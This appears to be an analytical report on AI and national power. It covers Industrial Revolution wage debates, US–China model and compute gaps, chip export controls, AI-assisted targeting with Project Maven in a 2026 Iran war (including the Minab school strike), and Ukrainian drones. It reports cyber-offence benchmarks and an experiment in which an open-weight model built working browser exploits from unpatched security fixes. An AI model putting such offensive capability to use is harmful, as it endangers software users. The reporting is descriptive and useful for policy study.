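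Researchers who compared AI with electricity concluded that armed forces will gain more from close ties to a large pool of AI engineers than from star researchers or the most advanced systems. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. This estimate depends on how well the analogy holds, and important effects could still come sooner. Prussia won a war using railways, and Germany won one using radio, long before either technology had spread to every possible military use.

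### Wages in the early Industrial Revolution

A technology can make a country richer and stronger without raising its workers' pay much. Friedrich Engels made this complaint about England in 1845, and the economic historian Robert Allen named the period of slow wage growth after him. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (what pay could buy) rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

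Allen explained both periods with one model. New machines raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so its owners earned more. The rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late 18th century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the 19th. Capitalists invested part of these profits, and once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages rose along with productivity. If AI followed the same pattern, a bad period for workers would end when investment caught up. But the bad period in Britain ended because the additional machines required workers to run them. If AI can replace workers entirely, more investment will not necessarily raise their pay.

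Great-power conflict may also have held wages down. Other historians blame expensive food on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846. Allen set these causes aside because his model reproduced the pattern without them, but they may still have contributed.

Historians disagree about how large the gap was, or whether there was one. Using newer data, Crafts (2020) estimated in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that output per worker grew by about 38 percent between 1780 and 1840. Estimates of real earnings over the same period vary much more. The lowest comes from Charles Feinstein's data, the highest from Gregory Clark, and one in between from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf.

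| Estimate of real earnings | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's pay data with Allen's cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show wages growing faster than output per worker, with no pause. Humphries and Weisdorf's figures show wages almost keeping up. Allen and Crafts both saw no good reason to prefer Clark's series, so some gap still seems more likely than none. Crafts raised a different objection, that a wage can buy little and still cost the employer a lot. If a mill worker's pay and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves, the worker can buy no more bread, but the employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay him. Something like this happened in Britain, where exports such as cotton became much cheaper.

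Measured as a cost to employers, pay kept up with output over the long run. Allen's figures show the labour share falling from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 44.4 percent in 1860, while Crafts's show it rising to 60.2 percent. Profits still took a growing share, but at the expense of landowners' rents. Crafts also stressed that growth was slow. In the fifty years to 1820, output per worker rose by only about 16 percent and real earnings by 12 percent, while the population grew fast enough that wages would have fallen in earlier centuries. He concluded that the Industrial Revolution is not an example of rapid automation cutting the labour share.

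Both sides now use this history in arguments about AI. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, cites findings of large material gains after 1820 and a stable labour share from 1820 to 1870. Those dates leave out the worst of the pause, since Allen found no growth in real wages between 1800 and 1830.

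Evidence about particular trades is a better guide to displacement than the disputed national averages, which also hide what happened to workers replaced by machines. According to MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), handloom weavers' wages collapsed as power looms spread between 1800 and 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even though cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. They argue that automation raises pay only if it also creates new tasks for workers or enough hiring in related industries.

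### Machine-breaking and its suppression

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed machines that they thought would ruin their trades. Britain was at war with France for most of that time. The government sent troops against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

The next great wave of unrest, the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, came in peacetime and included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing grain by hand, and a horse-powered threshing machine did the work of five of them. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify parishes that had the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with machines and 13.6 percent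 of those without.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would distort the comparison. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by their soil, which did not depend on the labourers' mood. The share of heavy, clay-rich soil helps to predict where farmers grew wheat, the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably. Parishes with more heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots. The machines had a weaker effect on rioting near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, and a stronger effect where landowners had enclosed the common land.

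This is good evidence that machines can cause unrest, and that alternative jobs reduce it. It gives little support to CNAS's further claim that such unrest leads to nationalism and war. The rioters attacked machines, property and officials at home, and a period of political reform followed. General hardship does not seem to predict unrest well. *The jobs apocalypse*, a 2026 press article, reports that riots in England were less frequent in the middle of Engels' pause than later in the century, when wages were growing strongly.

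The government also responded severely in 1830, siding with the owners of machines even though the country was not at war. Army units put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though few were carried out. The French and Belgian revolutions of that year may have made the authorities more nervous, but the comparison with 1812 gives no clear sign that foreign rivalry made them harsher.

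Repressing the riots may not have kept new technology spreading. An earlier working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published version's abstract omits this finding, so the finding deserves less weight than the link between machines and riots. If it is right, a government that wants AI to spread quickly so it can compete with other powers has a practical reason to help displaced workers before they become angry.

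Today's governments also answer to different people than Britain's did during the industrial revolution. O'Connor notes in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* that Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. Labourers could riot, but most could not vote for compensation or for a nationalist party.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

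These comparisons rest on very few cases. Ding's theory draws largely on three industrial revolutions, and the debate over Engels' pause concerns one country. Scholars also chose the cases knowing how they ended. The aircraft carrier is a famous example because of what happened in the Pacific in the Second World War, and a naval analyst in 1920 would not have had that hindsight. The research also covers technologies unevenly. Ding and Dafoe found that a review of 60 cases of military innovation did not mention electricity.

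AI also differs from every technology on the list because it can do research on itself. Wei and Solingen wondered whether AI might be a special case, replacing workers so quickly that its self-replication became the main driver of its spread. If so, the long delays in Ding's cases would be a poor guide, and the country with the best model might gain much more from it than any past inventor did from a new technology.

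Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. Engineers used machine tools to make better machine tools, and they use computers to design the next generation of computers. These precedents weaken the claim that AI is entirely new, but people still had to come up with the ideas, and the number of people doing so limited the pace of improvement. AI that also supplies ideas could remove that limit.

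Slow invention seldom delayed the use of earlier technologies. Radio worked in 1899, but the US Navy waited for its officers to accept it. Faster research, even by AI, would not have changed their minds. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they rebuilt their factories around them, and most of the gain came from the rebuilding. Both delays support Horowitz's distinction between a technical breakthrough and its adoption.

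But AI may shorten some of these delays. It runs on computers and networks that most organisations already have, and it can write the software that connects it to their other systems. Adoption was already getting faster before AI. The IMF (2025), in its magazine *F&D*, describes the productivity gains from computing as unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early impact of steam. The historical record is therefore a better guide to changes that people have to accept, such as a new chain of command, than to how far ahead the best model could get.

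## Measurements of the American and Chinese positions

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese AI models were a few months behind the best American ones, even though the United States had received about seven times as much computing power for AI since 2022. The gap in models was smaller than the gap in hardware partly because a chip shortage pushed Chinese companies to get more out of each chip. China was also adding electricity supply much faster than the United States and had a stronger supply chain for robots.

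### How far behind the Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the gap between models by how long ago a leading model first scored as high as the follower's best model does now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model, which users can reach only through its developer, had first scored that high 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

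The 93-day figure depends partly on when Raschka counted. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking and defensive skills. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had already reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

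Raschka and Barry measured different skills, and Barry's estimate came out before Kimi's weights did. Including Kimi might not have changed it much, because Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap more directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, on three simulated networks, Kimi matched a closed model from June, which suggests a gap of about five months when Kimi's weights came out.

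The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Artificial Analysis's own indices also give different results. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the firm had scored Kimi at 55 on another scale, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

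| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

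It is less clear whether the gap in general ability is shrinking. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. In the 17-benchmark analysis, however, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, which had the largest of these three gaps in Raschka's data. All these estimates also exclude models that developers have not released publicly. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, so the gap between the best models in the two countries' laboratories could be larger than the gap between their public ones.

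### Chips, electricity, money and people

The difference in compute is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of the world's AI compute delivered since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from Taiwan that the American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, so the average chip there was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

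Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, which are useful because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. These records can miss chips that China makes for itself. They also show where a chip goes rather than who uses it, and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. These gaps probably make China look somewhat weaker than it is, but they would have to be enormous to change the ranking. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres operating or under construction in July were Chinese.

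China's own chip output is growing. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of Congress in April that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips that year and that another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000. These chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links many of its own into one system. The immediate obstacle is manufacturing. Chinese factories cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so they pass chips through older machines several times, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

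Huawei's systems use more power than comparable American ones, and China can supply the extra power. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 49 gigawatts on average. According to Chan, China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. About 80 percent of that was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. Even if the new capacity ran at a fifth of its maximum, it would supply 108 gigawatts, more than twice what American data centres are expected to use.

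In the United States, new power supplies take a long time to connect to the grid, and many towns oppose data centres. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House official, said that developers had announced far more American projects than they were on course to complete. Planned spending figures may therefore exaggerate the American lead.

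The American lead in planned spending is very large. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Edelman thought the largest American technology companies probably had more spare cash for AI than the Chinese Communist Party could raise. That would contradict the common assumption that a state-directed economy can always outspend private firms on a national priority.

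The two countries are more evenly matched in AI researchers. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers but that the United States attracts the most talented. Part of the American advantage therefore comes from people who could have worked for China, and it depends on US immigration policy and on whether such researchers still want to come. Segal also counted 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

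### Export controls on chips

The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and prevented the sale of EUV machines to China. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The rule covered chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. In October 2023, the administration extended the rule to those versions, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

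The second Trump administration has changed direction on chip exports to China more than once. In April 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20, which halted sales, and in July it said it would grant licences. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that he would allow exports of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering H200 licences case by case instead of presuming refusal. The strictest limits still applied to Nvidia's newest chips. By taking a share of the proceeds, the administration is treating the controls partly as a bargaining tool, which makes them harder to defend purely as a matter of security.

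Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so the small gap between models does not show that the controls failed. Chan concluded that the controls had slowed China by making large-scale training harder, though he also blamed a shortage of capital. Chinese companies compensated by designing models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and by storing numbers less precisely. Some also trained their models on answers from American ones. Chan thought this copying could explain only part of their progress, since Chinese laboratories have published innovations of their own.

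Some banned chips also reach China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch is suspicious but does not prove smuggling. Even if the entire $3.2 billion difference were banned chips, it would equal about two days of the four American companies' planned 2026 spending.

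The main argument for the controls is that a lead is valuable in a few dangerous fields. Chan, who is sceptical of relying on the controls, still wanted the United States to stay ahead in cybersecurity and to keep its technology away from China's armed forces. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue more broadly that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

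The main argument against the export controls is that they gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41 percent. Some of that change was automatic, because Nvidia could not sell its best products there, and China had aimed to lead in semiconductors since 2014. But Chan believed that the controls turned this long-standing goal into an urgent national effort. He compared China to a fast train chasing a bullet train, since the leading companies are also improving. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

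Whether the export controls are worthwhile therefore depends on when AI will matter most. If the next few years are decisive, slowing China now could justify controls that help its chipmakers later. If AI changes national power over decades, as electricity did, a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry could harm the United States more than the delay helped it.

### Chinese models in American companies

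Horowitz predicted in 2018 that AI would spread quickly if its main uses were commercial. American companies' adoption of Chinese models is a good test of this prediction, because these companies have the world's best models at home. Chan reported that downloads of Chinese models had overtaken those of American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer service program relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Edelman said companies had told him privately that they were uncomfortable using Chinese models but did so for routine work because the models cost about 5 percent as much as American ones.

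A growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups are also building on Chinese models, according to Chan. American laboratories have less commercial reason to publish strong open-weight models, so he suggested that the government offer them financial or other incentives to do so.

The use of Chinese models in the United States fairly strongly supports Horowitz's prediction, although the evidence does not show how common that use is. Chan named only one company, and Edelman was relaying private conversations. Downloads are also free and may not lead to any use, and American developers still earn far more from their models. Price may also become a weaker attraction. According to Willison, Moonshot charged the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol, and half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. But a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no supplier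 can cut off its access.

Horowitz was less accurate about who would build the models. He thought companies in several other countries might lead or follow closely, but the United States and China still produce nearly all of the best ones. The use of AI has spread much further than the ability to make it, but even that spread depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to pay for the next model.

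Governments cannot recall weights that are already public, including those of models with military uses. In an offline experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws by studying published security fixes that had not yet reached users. It could not do the same to Google's Chrome. Such attacks used to require a lot of expertise or special access to a leading closed model.

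### Whether China is racing

Chan argues that China is competing in several areas of AI at once, and that its government is not aiming to reach AGI first. Officials want cheaper models, wide adoption and machines that use AI in the physical world. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are trying them on assembly lines.

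CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) argues that competition over frontier AI is already under way and unavoidable, and that China is unlikely to cooperate on its dangers. It argues that near-equal capabilities would tempt both countries to lower their ethical standards, so the United States should extend its lead as far as possible. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, told the Carnegie Endowment that a major concern was China coming to dominate the global supply of AI, from chips to applications. These arguments concern what is at stake and do not establish that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. China could come to dominate the supply of AI without doing so.

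China's behaviour has two possible explanations. Its government may prefer spreading AI to pursuing the frontier, or its companies may have too few chips to do otherwise. Chan thinks both are true. If the shortage is the main reason, China could start racing for AGI as soon as it has enough compute. DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about achieving AGI, and Chan likens the country's chip programme to the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues' case for American restraint depends on China preferring to spread AI, so it would be much weaker if only the shortage were holding China back.

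Some Americans also benefit from talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the defence companies Palantir and Scale AI cited China while pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and then won lucrative contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejected the common claim that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Edelman thought American leaders mostly used the race to justify policies they already wanted, while in China it was a more genuine political and economic motive. He and Chan both found the word "race" too simple, but they disagreed about which country it fitted better.

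### What a lead in models is worth

Compute limits how much a country can do with a model after training it. If the United States and China had equally good models that needed the same compute per task, the United States could run about seven times as many copies, with 72 percent of the world's AI compute to China's 10 percent. If Chinese models needed only half as much compute per task, the advantage would fall to 3.6 times. So even if the two countries' models were only three months apart, there could be a much larger difference in how much work each country's AI can do.

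The larger capacity is valuable only if people use it. Edelman said that power comes from spreading AI through an economy, and that China was "wiring the factory floor" while American laboratories pursued benchmarks. He bet that the United States would keep inventing the best models but thought it might be slower to spread them. The figures on downloads and robots do not settle this, because they do not measure how much more Chinese factories or American offices produce as a result. Benchmark scores also do not show whether an army has connected a model to its weapons or trained its officers to use it.

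A short lead is easiest to turn into power in cybersecurity. If American companies get a model for finding software flaws six months before China does, they can repair many of those flaws before a Chinese model finds them. Chan warned that China might get such a model first and try it on American defences. The lead's value depends on how quickly people install the repairs. GLM-5.3 succeeded against Firefox because the fixes already existed but had not reached the browser's users.

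## The record of AI in war and in military organisations

AI has made the American armed forces much faster at choosing targets, but by late November 2026 they had not won the war with Iran after nine months. In Ukraine, cheap drones have destroyed a great deal of Russian equipment without giving either side a breakthrough. China's armed forces have bought AI from more than a thousand suppliers but have never used it in a war.

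### Project Maven, from drone video to targeting

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the problem with a 2022 estimate from an executive at the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of the company's images. Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place.

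Programs that labelled images solved only part of this problem. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts had been spending 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

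The system marks a possible target with a yellow box. An operator checks it, uses distance, time and fuel to compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one screen. This used to take eight or nine separate systems. From late 2024 until the Pentagon replaced it in 2026, Anthropic's Claude let users ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

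In 2018 Horowitz expected battle management to be among the hardest uses of AI for a military to adopt. The United States took nine years to get from labelling video to using a battle-management system, Maven, in a large war. It probably succeeded because Maven fits existing routines. The same kinds of officers direct the same aircraft and missiles, so few of them lose status. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made Maven a permanent programme, and the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for it and a related network in the 2027 fiscal year. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its wider plan to connect all its forces or to measure progress.

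Estimates of how much work Maven saves vary widely. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) reported in October that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person could now do it in four hours. If those 50 people worked 40-hour weeks, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four.

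| Who made the claim | What it compares | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of US Army exercises, 2023–2024 | About 20 targeting staff against more than 2,000 in the Iraq war | One hundredth of the staff |
| CSIS | Targets struck in a day with and without the system | 10 times as many |
| An unnamed official | Targeting speed with computer vision, then with language models as well | 10 times, then another 5 times |
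| Sankar | Staff time to plan 1,000 strikes | One thousandth of the time |

These figures measure different things, and most come from people who built or bought the system. When Al-Monitor (2026) reported on Maven in April, the Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on how well it had performed in Iran. Speed also has to be weighed against accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather. Newer versions may do better, but there are no comparable public figures for them.

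### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

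The first day, the most famous evidence for AI in war, is weaker evidence than it looks. Sankar's own comparison implies that before AI, 50 people could prepare 1,000 strikes for a single day if they had two weeks. The attackers chose when to start, so they had time to prepare. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that Central Command had also been compiling lists of fixed targets in Iran for decades, and that AI was mostly a tool for finding unknown or moving targets. Maven therefore probably contributed more in the following weeks, when planners had to find new targets and check what they had already hit. Klare describes the system reviewing damage reports and producing a new list within minutes.

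Faster targeting did not end the war. In July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, according to officials cited by Axios. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still fighting in November under Khamenei's son, attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that still risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

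Maven may have helped even though the United States failed to win the war. American forces hit 1,500 air-defence targets in the first 38 days, and destroying those sooner may have saved pilots' lives. A slower campaign might have gone worse. But Maven's users wanted to strike more targets in less time, and the outcome of the war depended on whether Iran's government would give in, which no number of strikes could guarantee. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and it failed to win those wars.

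### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Klare puts it at more than 170. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and had not released its findings by 26 November. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported pressure from Congress in July. Most of what is publicly known therefore comes from unnamed officials.

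These officials agree that the basic mistake was in American databases, which still listed the building as military. It had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Officers at Central Command worked out the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026). For years, satellite images had shown a separate entrance, new walls and a playground. An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder.

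Officials disagree about AI's part in the mistake. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who maintained the target list, and Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search would have found the school. In September, Bloomberg's sources, describing the unreleased inquiry, blamed rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI as well as the old intelligence, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

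Both accounts can be true. The database was wrong before any AI system used it, but a reviewer with less time is less likely to notice the error. One person planning 1,000 strikes in four hours, as Sankar described, would have about 14 seconds for each. Other people may review the targets separately, so this figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts CNN's reporting, in which sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned that intelligence was out of date, and that senior officers ignored the warnings for "expediency". If the sources are right, there was a technical safeguard and officers overrode it to save time.

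Palantir and Anthropic both stress that people make the decisions. Palantir's Sankar denied that AI picks targets. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used his company's AI to choose targets. Amnesty accused him of shifting the blame. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model on a secret network cannot vouch for that use or rule it out.

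It is still unclear whether a person or a program put the school on that day's list, whether Claude processed any information about it, or who gave the final approval. No one outside the military knows whether AI has made such errors more or less common. In 1988, long before Maven, an overwhelmed crew on the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without such checks, he said, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

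### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine have relied much less on AI. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft carrying a camera and an explosive, and a soldier steers it into a target by watching the video. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025 for about $2.6 billion, or roughly $580 each.

In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones never reached their targets. On those figures, Ukraine used 2.5 to 5 drones, worth about $1,450 to $2,900, for each one that reached its target. Many that arrived did not destroy what they hit, but they still cost far less than a tank.

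Many drones fail because the enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. A partly autonomous drone can lock on to a target its pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch without the link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous final approach raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, one such drone makes as many successful strikes as five ordinary ones, so it is worth buying at up to five times the price. But Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, well under 1 percent of its total, so nearly all of the damage done by its drones that year came from ones that people flew by hand.

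A drone can follow a target that a pilot has picked more easily than it can find one on its own. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian in the drone business, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting found fewer than half of the targets because soldiers camouflage them.

Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's successful ideas, usually within about a year. In the spring of 2024, Russia began using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable and so cannot be jammed, and Ukraine was using them in large numbers in 2025. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in June 2024. Russia's defence minister announced a similar branch that December, and it was operating by November 2025. Russia also bought long-range Shahed drones from Iran in 2022, learned to build them, and by the second half of 2025 was launching about 5,000 long-range drones a month, including decoys. The United States,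 which was not fighting for survival, took until December 2025 to deploy its own copy of the Shahed, which costs about $35,000.

This record supports Horowitz's prediction that numbers would matter again, but AI is only a small part of the reason. Numbers alone have also not been enough to win. Russia has more soldiers, money, heavy artillery and even drones than Ukraine, though Ukraine has been better at producing new kinds of drones, as Common Dreams notes. In 2025 Russia captured less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory. Drones made attacking harder once both armies had them, as machine guns did in the First World War.

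### The Pentagon as a buyer

The United States adopted Maven more easily than it adopted cheap drones. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, according to press reports. In 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, relaxed the purchasing rules, and the Pentagon began a programme costing about $1 billion to buy several hundred thousand small attack drones by 2027. It planned to pay about $5,000 each for the first 30,000, nearly nine times what Ukraine expected to pay for an FPV drone. Stricter American rules on Chinese parts explain some of the difference. The Pentagon was also placing much smaller orders, as Ukraine planned to buy 30,000 drones every two or three days.

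Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its model Claude was Maven's language model until early 2026. When the two renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which required Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their military products, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results.

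The armed forces could not stop using Claude at once, and reportedly used it in the first strikes on Iran despite Trump's order (Angelo, 2026, *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another company's model to classified systems took a lot of work. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government later stated in a lawsuit that it had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, in strikes on Iran. The government made this statement while defending Musk's data centre, so it had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance.

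By October the Pentagon had replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Sankar, Palantir's CTO, said the change had no effect on operations, but he has an interest in saying so because Palantir sells the ability to switch between models. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*, that Palantir had not broken with Anthropic and that Sankar said he did not regret the partnership.

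If Sankar is right, the dispute is evidence against the idea that the best model will decide the military balance. The Pentagon lost access to one of the world's best models during a war and replaced it within about eight months. One of the replacements was Nvidia's Nemotron, an open-weight model that China's armed forces could also download. Maven's data connections and trained users would have been much harder to replace.

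### The Chinese armed forces

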